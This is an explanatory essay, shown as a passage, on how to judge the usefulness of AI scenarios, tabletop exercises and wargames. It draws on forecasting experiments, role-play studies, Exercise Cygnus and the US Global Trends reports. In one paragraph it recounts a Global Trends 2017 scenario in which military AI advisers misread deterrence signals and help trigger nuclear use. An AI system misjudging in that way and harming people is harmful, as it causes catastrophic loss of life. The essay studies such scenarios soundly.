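# How useful were past AI scenarios, tabletop exercises and wargames?

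## What AI scenario exercises are and how their usefulness can be tested

AI scenario exercises are organised attempts to imagine how artificial intelligence might develop and what people would do about it. They take three main forms. A written scenario describes a future that its writers consider plausible, though not necessarily the most likely. In a tabletop exercise, people take roles and discuss how they would respond to an imagined situation. In a wargame, opposing players make decisions that change what happens next. Governments, research institutes and independent writers have applied these methods to AI. In July 2026 the British government's science office set out five courses that AI might take by 2030, so that officials could test policies against them, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026).

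Wargames and scenarios were in use long before AI was a subject for them. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), two Prussian officers, von Reiswitz and his son, wrote the rules of the first modern wargame in the 1820s, and the chief of the Prussian general staff introduced it to the army. Written scenarios also came out of military planning. *A history of futures* (Haasnoot and Middelkoop, 2012) traces them to Herman Kahn, who used them at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the 1950s to show that US military plans rested on wishful thinking. The oil company Shell then brought the technique into business. Climate and water planners adopted it later, and some of their scenarios are now old enough to check against what happened, so much of the thinking about how to judge a scenario comes from those fields.

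### How each form works

In *Useful global-change scenarios*, Parson (2008) defines a scenario as a description of potential future conditions developed to inform decisions under uncertainty. Most practitioners build scenarios with a method associated with Shell, which is based on two uncertainties. The British government's manual, *The Futures Toolkit*, describes the steps. A group of at least eight to twelve people lists the forces driving change and places each on a grid according to how important it is and how uncertain its outcome is. They turn each force that is both important and uncertain into an axis between two opposite outcomes, then cross two independent axes to get four possible worlds. For AI, one axis might run from slow to fast technical progress and the other from close cooperation between governments to none. The participants name each world and describe life in it, and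 someone writes up the results. The workshop takes four or five hours, not including the writing.

*Polyscene* (2026), a paper on generating scenarios with planning software, says that analysts want each scenario to be plausible, internally consistent and relevant to the decision at hand, and want the scenarios in a set to differ from one another. Some of the best-known AI scenarios are instead single detailed, dated stories that one author or a small team wrote by starting from the present and working forward year by year.

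A tabletop exercise needs a room, a facilitator and people who know their own organisation's powers. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), distinguishes basic tabletops from advanced ones. In a basic tabletop, the imagined situation stays fixed, and the group works through a list of problems while someone records the answers. In an advanced one, the facilitator hands out prepared messages that change the situation as the players talk.

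According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, a wargame needs people making decisions, friction that makes those decisions hard, and consequences the players must respond to. Determining those consequences is called adjudication. An expert may rule on what happens, the players may agree on it, or a computer model or fixed rules may settle it. Many games add dice because chance matters in real conflicts.

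In an invented example of a round, the year is 2029 and the three teams are the US government, an American AI company and the Chinese government. The facilitator tells only the company that its newest model can break into the software that runs power grids. Each team has twenty minutes to write its orders in secret. The company decides to inform Washington and hold back the model for three months. The US team, once informed, demands exclusive access for its military. The Chinese team knows none of this and orders its spies to steal the company's newest model. The facilitator reads all three sets of orders, judges that the delay has given the company time to tighten its security, and puts the chance of a successful theft at one in three. She rolls a die, with a one or a two meaning success, and gets a two. She tells the Chinese team what it has stolen, but tells the Americans only that an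 unusual amount of data has left the company. The next round is set three months later.

In a tabletop version, the same officials would all be on one side. Regardless of their earlier decisions, they would receive a message that a foreign state had stolen the model, and they would discuss which agency had the authority to do what. In a written scenario, the writer would decide that the theft succeeded and continue the story.

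The facilitator made up the one-in-three chance, and a roll of five would have produced a different game. For this reason, the UK Ministry of Defence warns that wargames are neither predictive nor reproducible, that people can draw false lessons from a single run, and that adjudicators can become the dominant player. Games are better for producing ideas that people can then check. Between 1942 and 1945, a Royal Navy unit gamed out attacks on convoys and theorized that German submarines were firing from inside the convoy, not outside it. The theory was right, but it took evidence from the sea to confirm it.

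In practice, the terms "tabletop exercise" and "wargame" overlap. FEMA allows players' decisions to shape an advanced tabletop, and NATO Allied Command Transformation accepts scripted messages in place of a live enemy in a wargame. Readers can learn more about an event from whether it had opposing players, and whether their choices altered what came next, than from what its organisers called it.

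### Product, process and three tests of success

*Predicting, deciding, learning* (Hulme and Dessai, 2008) points out that a scenario can be a product, a process or both. The product is the text or, for a game, the after-action report, in which the organisers describe what happened and what they conclude. The process is what the participants go through. Either can have value without the other. A workshop may change how twelve officials think even if nobody reads the report, and a scenario that three people wrote in private may influence thousands of readers. Wargamers make a similar distinction between learning *through* players' decisions, which benefits the players, and learning *from* them, which benefits whoever commissioned the game.

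Hulme and Dessai use the British national climate scenarios published between 1991 and 2002 to illustrate three ways of judging whether scenarios succeed. Which one is used determines where to look for evidence. Scenarios have predictive success if the future turned out as they envisaged, decision success if people went on to make good decisions, and learning success if they engaged people and enabled them to learn.

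The predictive test is the easiest to carry out. *How do UK climate scenarios compare with recent observations?* (Dessai and Hulme, 2008) compared four generations of UK climate scenarios with the temperature record for central England. It found that central England had warmed faster than most of the scenarios projected, particularly in summer.

The decision test is harder to apply, as Haasnoot and Middelkoop found when they reviewed six decades of Dutch water planning. Suppose the government decides against raising a dike and no great flood comes for thirty years. The decision looks good, but it would look terrible in other futures that were equally likely at the time, in which the flood did come. We can observe only one of these futures, so Haasnoot and Middelkoop assessed robustness instead. They asked whether the scenarios covered enough of the knowable uncertainties to give planners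 a chance of making a decision that would work well across many futures.

For AI exercises, decision success needs to be split into decision relevance and uptake, because an exercise can be closely relevant to a choice without any document mentioning it, or be cited often without being relevant to any choice. Surprise also needs its own test, since a scenario can get its main story wrong and still have presented the crucial event to its readers in time.

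| Test | What it asks | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How closely did what the scenario depicted match what later happened? | Dated, checkable claims, and a grader other than the author |
| Surprise | How far did the exercise reduce the number of important later events that its users had not considered? | Users' expectations, on paper, from before and after the exercise |
| Decision relevance | Did the exercise bear on a choice that someone had to make, and could it have changed that choice? | A named decision, a person with the power to take it, and options still open at the time |
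| Uptake | Did later plans, rules, budgets, training or further work use the findings? | Documents that connect a particular finding to a particular change |
| Learning | Did participants or readers change in what they know, believe or can do? | Measurements before and after, preferably with a comparison group |

### Accuracy

Take a scenario that makes twenty separate claims about the next five years, each with an 80% chance of coming true. If the claims are independent of one another, the chance that all twenty come true is

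$$0.8^{20} \approx 0.012,$$

or about 1%. The author should expect sixteen hits and four misses. A critic who marks the story as one forecast will therefore call it wrong 99 times out of 100, even though the author judged every single claim correctly. A detailed scenario has to have its claims marked one at a time.

Claims in a story are rarely independent. If chip production stalls, every claim that depends on more chips fails. Such links raise the chance that every claim comes true above 1%, but they also make it more likely that many claims fail together, so it helps if graders note which misses share a cause.

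Accuracy scores can make a scenario look more insightful than it was. Anyone can score highly by predicting that AI systems will be somewhat better in two years, and graders can considerably influence the score by choosing which sentences count as claims. A useful check is to ask how many of the same claims a reader would have got right by extending the trends of the time.

The scores can also be unfair to scenarios that nobody intended as forecasts. A projection of an epidemic without a vaccine is useful to an official who reads it and orders the vaccine. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* argues that a scenario is well designed if it serves its users' question, even if its assumptions never come true. But this defence has limits. Parson describes teams of climate researchers who published a range of emissions scenarios and then declined to say even whether the middle of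 the range was more likely than the ends, calling the scenarios "all plausible" or "equally sound". He accepts that probabilities may be unworkable for a complicated story in words. But he also reports the criticism that calling a scenario plausible already requires a rough judgement of probability, and that withholding that judgement deprives some users of what they need.

### Surprise and hindsight

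Surprise has a convenient measure, borrowed from information theory. If someone gave an event the probability $p$ beforehand and the event then happens, the surprise in bits is

$$-\log_2 p.$$

An event that someone gave a 50% probability causes 1 bit of surprise when it happens, and one they gave 5% causes about 4.3 bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit. If an exercise raises its participants' probability for an event from 5% to 50% and the event later happens, the exercise has reduced their surprise by about 3.3 bits.

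An exercise could score well just by making participants expect everything, unless the measure also counts the events that don't happen, each with a surprise of $-\log_2(1-p)$. Suppose there are twenty possible shocks, participants put each at 5%, and one occurs. Their total surprise is 5.7 bits, made up of 4.3 bits for the shock that occurs and about 0.07 bits for each of the nineteen that don't. If an alarming exercise raises all twenty probabilities to 50%, the surprise from the shock that occurs falls to 1 bit, but the total rises to 20 bits because participants now expect ten shocks and only one occurs.

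All of this requires people to write down their probabilities first, because memory is a poor substitute. Before President Nixon's visit to China in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, and afterwards asked them to recall their answers. *Looking Backward and Forward* (Bernstein, 2016) reports that people who had thought it unlikely that Nixon would meet Mao later remembered having thought it likely. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. In experiments published in 1975, Fischhoff found that people who knew how a story ended rated that ending as more probable than people who did not, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. Replications have had mixed results. FORRT's replication database entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success, by Chen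 and colleagues in 2021 with 890 participants, and two failures, one of them from 2025. Writing expectations down in advance takes so little effort that it is worth doing whatever the size of the effect turns out to be.

Wargaming's most famous testimonial comes from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who told the US Naval War College in 1950 that officers had played the war with Japan in so many ways that nothing in it had surprised them, "absolutely nothing except the Kamikaze tactics". He may have been right about how well the games prepared people. But he was speaking five years after winning the war, and with enough games almost any event will have come up in one of them. His remark doesn't show whether the officers gave such an event any weight at the time.

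Earlier research gives reason to expect scenarios to do badly on this test. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), in which RAND researchers reviewed 52 studies, cites an examination of twenty scenario studies of US national security, all of which tended to extend current concerns into the future. It also reports an argument that the two-line recipe tends to exclude strange combinations of events, because they look like errors of logic in the workshop. Haasnoot and Middelkoop found that none of the Dutch water scenarios they examined included surprises.

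### Decisions that change for better or worse

An exercise can affect a decision only if it changes somebody's views enough for them to choose a different option. Suppose a cyberattack would cost an agency 100, and the agency can avert the whole loss by spending 10 on preparation. Preparing is worthwhile if the risk of an attack is above 10%, since 10% of 100 is 10. The agency believes the risk is 5%, so it does nothing. Its staff then take part in an exercise, come away believing the risk is 20%, and prepare.

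| True risk | Average loss averted | Cost of preparing | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 10 | gain of 10 |
| 5% | 5 | 10 | loss of 5 |

The exercise and the change of policy are the same in both rows. Whether the change did any good depends on the true risk, and the exercise provided no evidence about that. A vivid exercise with a good facilitator could have persuaded the staff in either case, so a changed decision is not necessarily a benefit. A change of belief also doesn't always change a decision. For example, an exercise that raised the agency's estimate from 1% to 9%, or from 12% to 40%, would not have changed its policy.

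Waiting to see whether an attack happens is a limited test of whether preparing for it was worthwhile. Even if the true risk is 20%, there is an 80% chance that no attack comes and the agency that prepared appears to have wasted its money.

Organisers can easily overstate an exercise's relevance to decisions, since almost any topic bears on some decision. Relevance depends on whether the participants had the power to act and whether the choice was still open. Parson judged the links between climate scenarios and practical decisions to be weak and indirect, mainly because the scenarios came from large official assessments that were not aimed at any particular decision-maker. Even when the right people attend, the European Environment Agency notes that managers may reject a scenario if it presents a threat to which they have no workable response.

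### Uptake and the missing counterfactual

Uptake is attractive to evaluators because it leaves written records. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Standing Panel News* suggests comparing policies and the allocation of resources before and after an exercise, and the LSE Public Policy Group looked for the effects of eight British government foresight projects across departments. The difficulty is showing that an exercise caused the changes that followed it.

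In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson ran a five-month wargame of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to carry the British army across the Channel in seven days, with 42 ships. In the game, only 22 ships were operating by the tenth day and the crossing took 34 days, by which time the Germans had won. The UK Ministry of Defence credits the game with new mobilisation plans, joint planning with Belgium and, ultimately, the British army being in the right place in 1914. It also lists the Entente Cordiale among the consequences, but Britain and France signed that in April 1904, the year before the game.

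The game may still have had an effect despite that slip, and planners can act on findings like the shipping figures. But the slip shows how readily a promoter of wargaming credits a game with whatever happened around the same time. To judge the game's effect, we would need to know what would have happened without it. British planners had other reasons to worry about Germany in 1905, and they might have discovered the shortage of ships without a game, by counting the ships they had.

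Statistical studies have the same problem. The European Environment Agency review found only one empirical study that compared scenario use with organisations' performance. In two British industries, water supply and IT consulting, companies that used scenarios had higher profits and returns on capital. Scenarios may have helped them, but it is just as plausible that profitable companies have more money and time to spare for scenarios. Overall, the review found little compelling evidence for the large claims often made for the method.

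Evaluators can create a counterfactual by randomly assigning people to an exercise or to something else. This is feasible with students in a laboratory but rarely with a cabinet. Alternatively, evaluators can test the weaker claim that an exercise was one of the things that helped bring about a change. The Association of Professional Futurists calls this contribution and distinguishes it from attribution, the claim that the exercise caused the change. Minutes, drafts and budget lines from the time can support a claim of contribution. An organiser's recollection is weaker evidence, particularly if the organiser wants to run another exercise.

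Even when scenarios are known to have been used, the way they were used can defeat their purpose. In 2006 the Dutch weather institute deliberately published four climate scenarios, with no central one, so that water managers would have to plan for a range. In 2008 a national agreement prescribed a single scenario for each type of problem. A year later the institute concluded that the milder scenarios had become less plausible, and the official guidance was out of date, according to Haasnoot and Middelkoop. Judged only by whether they were used, the scenarios succeeded. Climate information also often goes unused because people find it too complex or not relevant enough, according to Skelton, Porter and colleagues (2017), in *The social and scientific values that shape national climate scenarios*. Lack of use is therefore little evidence of whether the information was correct. Secret exercises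 may also have effects that no outsider can trace.

### Learning and the pleasure of taking part

People generally enjoy these exercises, and organisers report their enjoyment as a finding, but it is weak evidence of learning. *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of forecasting research, cites an experiment in which scenarios made participants' forecasts less accurate. It adds that decision-makers still like receiving scenarios and believe in their merits.

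Better evidence comes from asking people the same questions before and after an exercise. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* recommends such surveys and suggests a later follow-up to see whether people do their jobs differently. The evidence on whether exercises help in real emergencies is weaker, and *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* observes that participants' own impressions are often the main source. Haasnoot and Middelkoop had no measurements, so they looked for signs of an effect in official documents, such as a policy paper that names an earlier scenario study as its starting point. This is reasonable for events decades in the past, though it partly measures whether a study was used rather than whether it helped.

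Players can change their beliefs during an exercise without those beliefs becoming more accurate. In the invented game above, they might leave convinced that AI companies cannot keep their models safe from spies, only because a die came up two. A before-and-after survey would still record a large shift. The change counts as useful learning only if something outside the game supports the new belief.

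### Exercises that change what they depict

A scenario about people, unlike a forecast of rain, can change what it describes, because those people may read it and act on it. *Socio-economic futures in climate change impact assessment* lists this reflexivity as one of the critical problems in analysing how societies change.

A warning can turn out wrong because people heed it. Grierson's game ended with France beaten before Britain could intervene, but in 1914 the British army arrived in time. If the Ministry of Defence's account of the game's influence is even partly right, the outcome differed because people acted on the game's warning. An AI scenario that depicted the theft of a powerful model would turn out wrong for the same reason if it frightened a company into protecting the model.

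A scenario can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose a widely read story portrays two countries racing to build military AI. Officials in each country conclude that the other is bound to race, and fund programmes they would otherwise have put off. The story then scores well on accuracy and very well on uptake, even though it may have left both countries worse off.

So a scenario's accuracy score doesn't show whether it did good or harm. Forecasters whose predicted disaster never came can claim that their warning prevented it, but that claim deserves belief only when there is evidence for the steps in between. If a scenario is said to have prevented a theft, the evidence would be a record that the company tightened its security because of the scenario, and signs that thieves tried and failed. If it is said to have encouraged a race, the evidence would be officials citing the scenario before they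 committed the money, and some indication that they had not already made up their minds. Scenario writers can make such claims easier to test by stating what they expect if nobody acts and what they expect if somebody does.

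## What experiments and pandemic exercises show about rehearsing the future

Organisers have almost never compared people who took part in an AI exercise with similar people who did not, so the best evidence on whether rehearsing the future works comes from political forecasting, commercial and labour disputes, and pandemic planning. This evidence bears on three separate claims about exercises, which are that they make forecasts more accurate, that they help people respond better in a real emergency, and that they lead organisations to fix the problems that come up. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, an official may leave an exercise with a better forecast but have no budget to act on it.

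### Scenarios that made experts less accurate

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from experts on politics and economics for almost twenty years and published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*. He divided the experts by their style of thinking into hedgehogs, who explained most things with one big idea, and foxes, who drew on many smaller ideas and changed their minds more readily. Foxes made better forecasts than hedgehogs, but they lost that advantage when Tetlock put some of the experts through a scenario exercise.

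One exercise concerned the possible break-up of Canada, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, experts first estimated whether Canada would break up, and their probabilities added up to 1, as they should. They then assigned probabilities to each branch of a tree of more specific possibilities, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. The total rose to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among foxes. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2006), adds that foxes who specialised in the topic were the most prone to the error, and that Tetlock also tried the technique on the future of the Japanese economy. According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, hedgehogs dismissed scenarios that didn't fit their theories, and their accuracy did not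 change.

For example, suppose an expert puts the chance that Canada breaks up at 10%. Asked about four separate routes to a break-up, she finds each one easy to picture and gives each 8%, for a total of 32%. She still gives 85% to Canada staying together, so her numbers add up to 117%. Participants in such exercises commonly finish by rescaling their numbers to add up to 100%, which would lower her 32% to 27% (32 divided by 117). Her estimate has still nearly tripled, though she has learned nothing new about Canada. Tetlock's foxes also failed to return to their original estimates, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

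How much this costs depends on what happens next. Forecasting researchers often use the Brier score,

$$B = \sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability a forecaster gave to outcome $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. Canada stayed together, so the invented expert's score worsens from 0.02 to 0.15. If Canada had broken up, it would have improved from 1.62 to 1.07. Tetlock's experts raised their probabilities for events that then failed to happen, and on different questions the same exercise might have made them look wise. The totals of 1.58 and 2.09 are mistakes whatever happens.

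Participants in AI exercises probably make the arithmetic mistake too, because it isn't specific to politics and AI scenarios contain many vivid branches. It is less certain that they also lose accuracy, because dramatic outcomes may be more common in a fast-moving technology than in Canadian constitutional history.

### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

Tetlock and his colleagues later tested scenario training against a control group in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They randomly assigned 1,593 forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Some forecasters worked alone and others in teams. Each course took about 45 minutes. The scenario course taught people to imagine more futures and use decision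 trees, and it warned them against giving the possible outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 1. The probability course taught them to look up how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. The forecasters then spent the year answering questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a given date.

Forecasters given scenario training were slightly more accurate than those given no training, and those given probability training were slightly more accurate still. In the first week of a question, people working alone had average Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.44 with no training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. In the middle two weeks, the scenario group scored 0.40, no better than the untrained group, while the probability group scored 0.36. The researchers kept only the probability course in the second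 year. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that a later version of the training, also under an hour long, improved accuracy by 6 to 11% over a control group across four years of tournaments.

This is better evidence than Tetlock's earlier exercise, and it is more favorable to scenarios. But the course taught a skill that participants then applied to questions that stayed open for about three months on average, whereas an AI exercise usually immerses people in one story about the next several years. The tournament also measured forecasts, not decisions. The study of British water and IT companies did look at results, but it had no random assignment.

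Tetlock still saw a use for scenarios. In 2020 he and the forecasting specialist J. Peter Scoblic argued that scenarios often give too broad a view of the future to be useful and that forecasts give too narrow a one. According to Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020), their solution is to write several scenarios and then forecast nearer events that would suggest which scenario the world is heading toward. An AI exercise could do this with little extra effort by asking participants for probabilities on dated events before they leave.

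### Role-play and the outcomes of real conflicts

Tetlock's experts had no opponents to react to, unlike the players in a wargame. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tested whether acting out a conflict helps predict how it ends. He used six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise. Everyone worked from the same descriptions and chose from the same list of possible decisions.

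The first group, mostly students, simply judged which decision was most likely. The second was 21 game theorists, who specialize in the mathematics of strategic choice. The third was 933 people, also mostly students, who each took a role and acted out the conflict until they reached a decision or ran out of time. In the nurses' dispute, for example, two players represented management, two represented the union and one was a mediator. Each role-play counted as one forecast.

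| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists seeking government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Manufacturer proposing a sales partnership | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| American football players' pay claim | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| Steel company's investment decision | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| Drug company with a harmful product | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
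| Nurses' pay dispute | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| **Average correct** | **27%** | **28%** | **37%** | **64%** |

The game theorists' lead over unaided judgement comes almost entirely from the drug company case. Without it, their accuracy averages 28%, compared with 27% for unaided judgement and 61% for role-play. That case was also unusual because the role-players all played members of the company's board, and nobody played the consumers on the other side of the conflict.

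Some game theorists objected to the choice of cases. Six of those who declined to take part told Green that applying game theory to these problems was inappropriate, and the economist Herbert Gintis told him that predicting individual conflicts was "not what game theory is good at". Green responded with a second study, published in 2005, which added three conflicts of types that game theorists preferred. Across eight conflicts, game theorists were right 31% of the time, students using unaided judgement 32% and role-players 62%, according to *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004).

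J. Scott Armstrong argued in *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment* that the biases in the first study favoured game theory, so role-play's true advantage was probably larger. He was hardly neutral, since 119 of the 158 role-play forecasts came from experiments that he and his colleagues had run. Green also did not randomly assign people to the three methods, and the 21 game theorists were the few who agreed to help out of more than 500 he had contacted. Still, role-play beat unaided judgement in all six of the original conflicts, which is hard to explain by the selection of one or two cases.

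The result plausibly carries over to the parts of an AI game that resemble Green's conflicts, such as a company and a government bargaining over access to a model. It doesn't carry over to the pace of technical progress, because role-playing can't show when an AI system will be able to do something, so the facilitator has to supply that. AI games also tend to involve a series of decisions, so errors accumulate as they do in a detailed written scenario. If players had an independent 64% chance of getting each of four decisions right, they would get the whole sequence right only about 17% of the time. Green could also count how many of his groups reached each decision, which an organiser who runs a game once can't do.

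Senior participants may not help as much as organisers assume. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, reports that expertise did not appear to affect accuracy, although experts had expected it to.

An accurate role-play doesn't help if the people using it don't believe the result. When the New Zealand government split its remaining electricity generator into three in 1999, a competitor, Contact Energy, had its executives play the managers of the generating companies to see how those companies would behave. The executives ignored the result because the behaviour in the role-play was so far from what they thought sensible. One of Contact's managers later told Green that the exercise had correctly predicted what happened, as the company found out "to our cost".

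### Exercise Cygnus and what became of its lessons

Britain's Exercise Cygnus provides a much fuller test of whether anyone acts on an exercise, because a pandemic arrived just over three years later and a public inquiry then collected the documents. *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (Hallett, 2024) gives the inquiry's account. Over three days in October 2016, more than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local emergency partnerships and six prisons responded to an imaginary influenza pandemic. In the scenario, the pandemic was in its seventh week and would affect up to half of the population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths. The exercise centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre.

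The organisers concluded that Britain's plans, policies and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic, and they drew 22 detailed lessons. Hospitals, social care and the services that deal with the dead could not expand quickly enough. Organisations had planned separately, and staff relied on their memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of on the plans. If hospitals moved patients into care homes to free beds, the care system would need a great deal of support.

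In February 2017 a committee of ministers discussed pandemic flu. According to Hallett, they did not mention that conclusion but asked for work on keeping non-essential workers at home, on more radical ways to slow transmission, and on pandemics with a range of characteristics. Officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board the following month and left all three items out of its work plan. The committee of ministers never met again. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018, while civil servants prepared for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union. It had finished a draft emergency bill and some of the work on excess deaths. In June 2020, during the pandemic, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete.

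Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, told the inquiry that the no-deal preparations had made the country "match fit" for Covid-19, partly because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff. Hallett accepts that there were some benefits, but she concludes that the board would have missed its deadline even without the no-deal work. It was already short of resources in 2017, well before that work peaked. The board's existence may even have done some harm, because Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, said he had found it reassuring that there was a structure to deal with the lessons.

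The experience of pandemic exercises probably applies to AI better than any of the laboratory results. Pandemic planners had a responsible department, a national strategy and a long record of earlier pandemics, yet most of the lessons were not fully implemented. Many AI exercises start with none of these advantages. They may not produce the same kind of lesson, though. Cygnus tested existing plans, so its organisers could list specific gaps in them, but an AI exercise may have no plan to test.

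### Planning for the wrong disease

Hallett's best-known finding is that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic". She thinks it understandable that planners put influenza first, but objects that they effectively excluded everything else. Cygnus would have been limited even as practice for influenza, because it began in week seven of its imagined pandemic and nobody could practise stopping the virus early on. Hallett found that no British exercise before 2020 had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or lockdowns.

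But British officials had rehearsed for coronavirus outbreaks. Of the 13 exercises from 2003 to 2018 on the inquiry's timeline, five concerned SARS or MERS, two dangerous diseases caused by coronaviruses. One of them, Exercise Alice, took place eight months before Cygnus. The planners assumed that such diseases would cause a few hundred cases at most, and that influenza was the disease that would spread to everyone. Nobody in the health department or its public health agency combined the lessons of the two exercises and asked how to slow a new disease that was both dangerous and widespread. The association that represents local councils did not learn of Alice until 2022, and its chief executive said that knowing quarantine might be important would have changed local planning.

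So rehearsing a wider range of diseases would not have been enough. AI exercises could have the same problem if one team rehearses the theft of a model, another rehearses an AI-assisted cyberattack, and nobody considers the two together.

Establishing whether Cygnus improved the response to Covid-19 is much harder than establishing what happened to its lessons. Hallett concludes that Britain would have been "far better prepared" with a better system for exercises and if it had acted on the lessons of past ones. That is plausible for the shortages in social care, which would have mattered in almost any pandemic. But Hallett made this judgement with hindsight, and we cannot compare what happened with a case in which Britain completed all 22 lessons. Completing them would not have produced a mass testing system either, because Cygnus did not cover one.

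In autumn 2025 the government held a larger exercise, Pegasus, about a new enterovirus from a fictional island. According to a ministerial statement (Parallel Parliament, 2025), the three days of play covered the disease's emergence, containment and mitigation, so this time participants started at the beginning. Pegasus again used a single disease, although the government says the lessons will apply to others. The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which replaces the influenza strategy of 2011, draws on early findings from the exercise. The plans include services for large-scale testing and contact tracing, according to the UK government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*. The government acted on these findings faster than it did on those from Cygnus. It is unclear how much of this Pegasus caused, because officials who had lived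 through Covid-19 already had good reason to plan for mass testing.

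## Expert panels and official futures reports, 2004 to 2018

Unlike Exercise Cygnus, the first official and expert attempts to look ahead on AI had no existing plans to test. They mostly produced text that described trends, made recommendations or told short stories. Three are old enough to check against what happened later. American intelligence analysts wrote the Global Trends reports for policymakers. AI researchers met at Asilomar in California in 2009 to discuss fears about their own field. In 2018, a group of AI and security researchers imagined how people might misuse AI.

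### AI at the edge of Global Trends

The National Intelligence Council, which does long-range analysis for the US intelligence agencies, published a Global Trends report about every four years, usually looking 15 to 20 years ahead. For the 2004 edition, about the world in 2020, its analysts consulted hundreds of experts on five continents. Defense One's *What US Intelligence Thought 2020 Would Look Like* (2020) called the result prescient in some ways and "totally off in others". The analysts expected the next technological revolution to come from combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and new materials. None of their four scenarios was about AI; they covered globalisation led by Asia, lasting American dominance, a new caliphate, and a spiral of fear over terrorism and weapons.

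In a study for the National Intelligence Council (2008), a consulting firm chose six potentially disruptive technologies for the Council's 2008 report, *Global Trends 2025*. The six included service robots, clean coal and the internet of things, but not AI. The report's table of technologies lists AI as an obstacle, because the analysts doubted that it would be good enough for robots to spread. One scenario names six technologies that China and India adopt first, including biofuels and clean coal but not AI.

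The technology section of the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2030* (2012) highlights three developments in information technology: big data, social networks and "smart cities". It mentions AI in passing, as something that might help people find the right information in very large data sets, and describes this as highly uncertain. It gives several pages to robots and self-driving vehicles.

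AI had become a serious concern by the next edition of the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* (2017). The report warned that AI and automation threatened large numbers of jobs, including white-collar ones. It listed AI among the technologies that posed existential risks (risks to humanity's survival). It also said that AI without regulatory standards would probably be "inherently dangerous to humans", even if less capable than people.

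AI has only a small part in that edition's three scenarios, though. In "Islands", an economist looks back on twenty years of slow growth. AI is one of several causes, having disrupted more industries than economists had expected. In "Orbits", a story of rivalry between great powers, AI appears in one sentence, during a nuclear crisis. In "Communities", the mayor of a Canadian city describes how local governments and companies took over much of the work of national governments, and she never mentions AI.

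The council's record on jobs is mixed. Computerworld reported in 2008 that the council expected robots to be capable of taking over low-skilled jobs by 2025. Robots did spread in factories. The 2012 edition put the number of industrial robots at 1.2 million, and the International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million in 2024, or roughly 12% growth a year. But AI reached offices before care homes. The 2017 edition's warning about white-collar work came closer. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones.

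"Orbits" describes a nuclear crisis between India and Pakistan. The two countries abandon a treaty on sharing the Indus river, bombs go off in New Delhi, and cyberattacks leave both sides unsure what is happening. AI systems advising the military then mistake signals meant to deter for signs of an attack, and in 2028 one side uses a nuclear weapon. In reality, India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty in April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir. The two countries fought for four days in May but stopped well short of nuclear war.

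A reader could have predicted most of this from existing worries, so it is less impressive as foresight than it looks. The 2012 edition had already discussed the risk of nuclear miscalculation after a terrorist attack on India. The AI that misreads signals was new in 2017, and the fighting in 2025 provided no public test of it.

The technology chapters of 2012 and 2017 don't mention general-purpose language models or a few private companies leading development. In 2017 the analysts expected the states that led in technology to gain the power to set technical standards and ethical limits. Official futures work now gives AI much more prominence. NATO's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045* lists the race for AI and quantum superiority as one of six main trends, and the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* has a separate section on AI's long-term risks to jobs, societies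 and military stability.

There is little evidence that anyone acted on what Global Trends said about AI. The council reported 71,000 hits on its blog for the 2012 edition, and in 2017 it added five-year forecasts to make the report more useful to a new administration. Neither fact shows that an official changed a decision. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced that she was closing the group that wrote the series.

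### The Asilomar panel and loss of control

The AAAI, the main scientific society for AI researchers, set up its Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008. It asked the panel to consider what AI might achieve and when, including the possibility that machines would match or surpass human intelligence. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then the society's president, and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired the panel. After several months of discussion by email and phone, the members met at Asilomar in February 2009.

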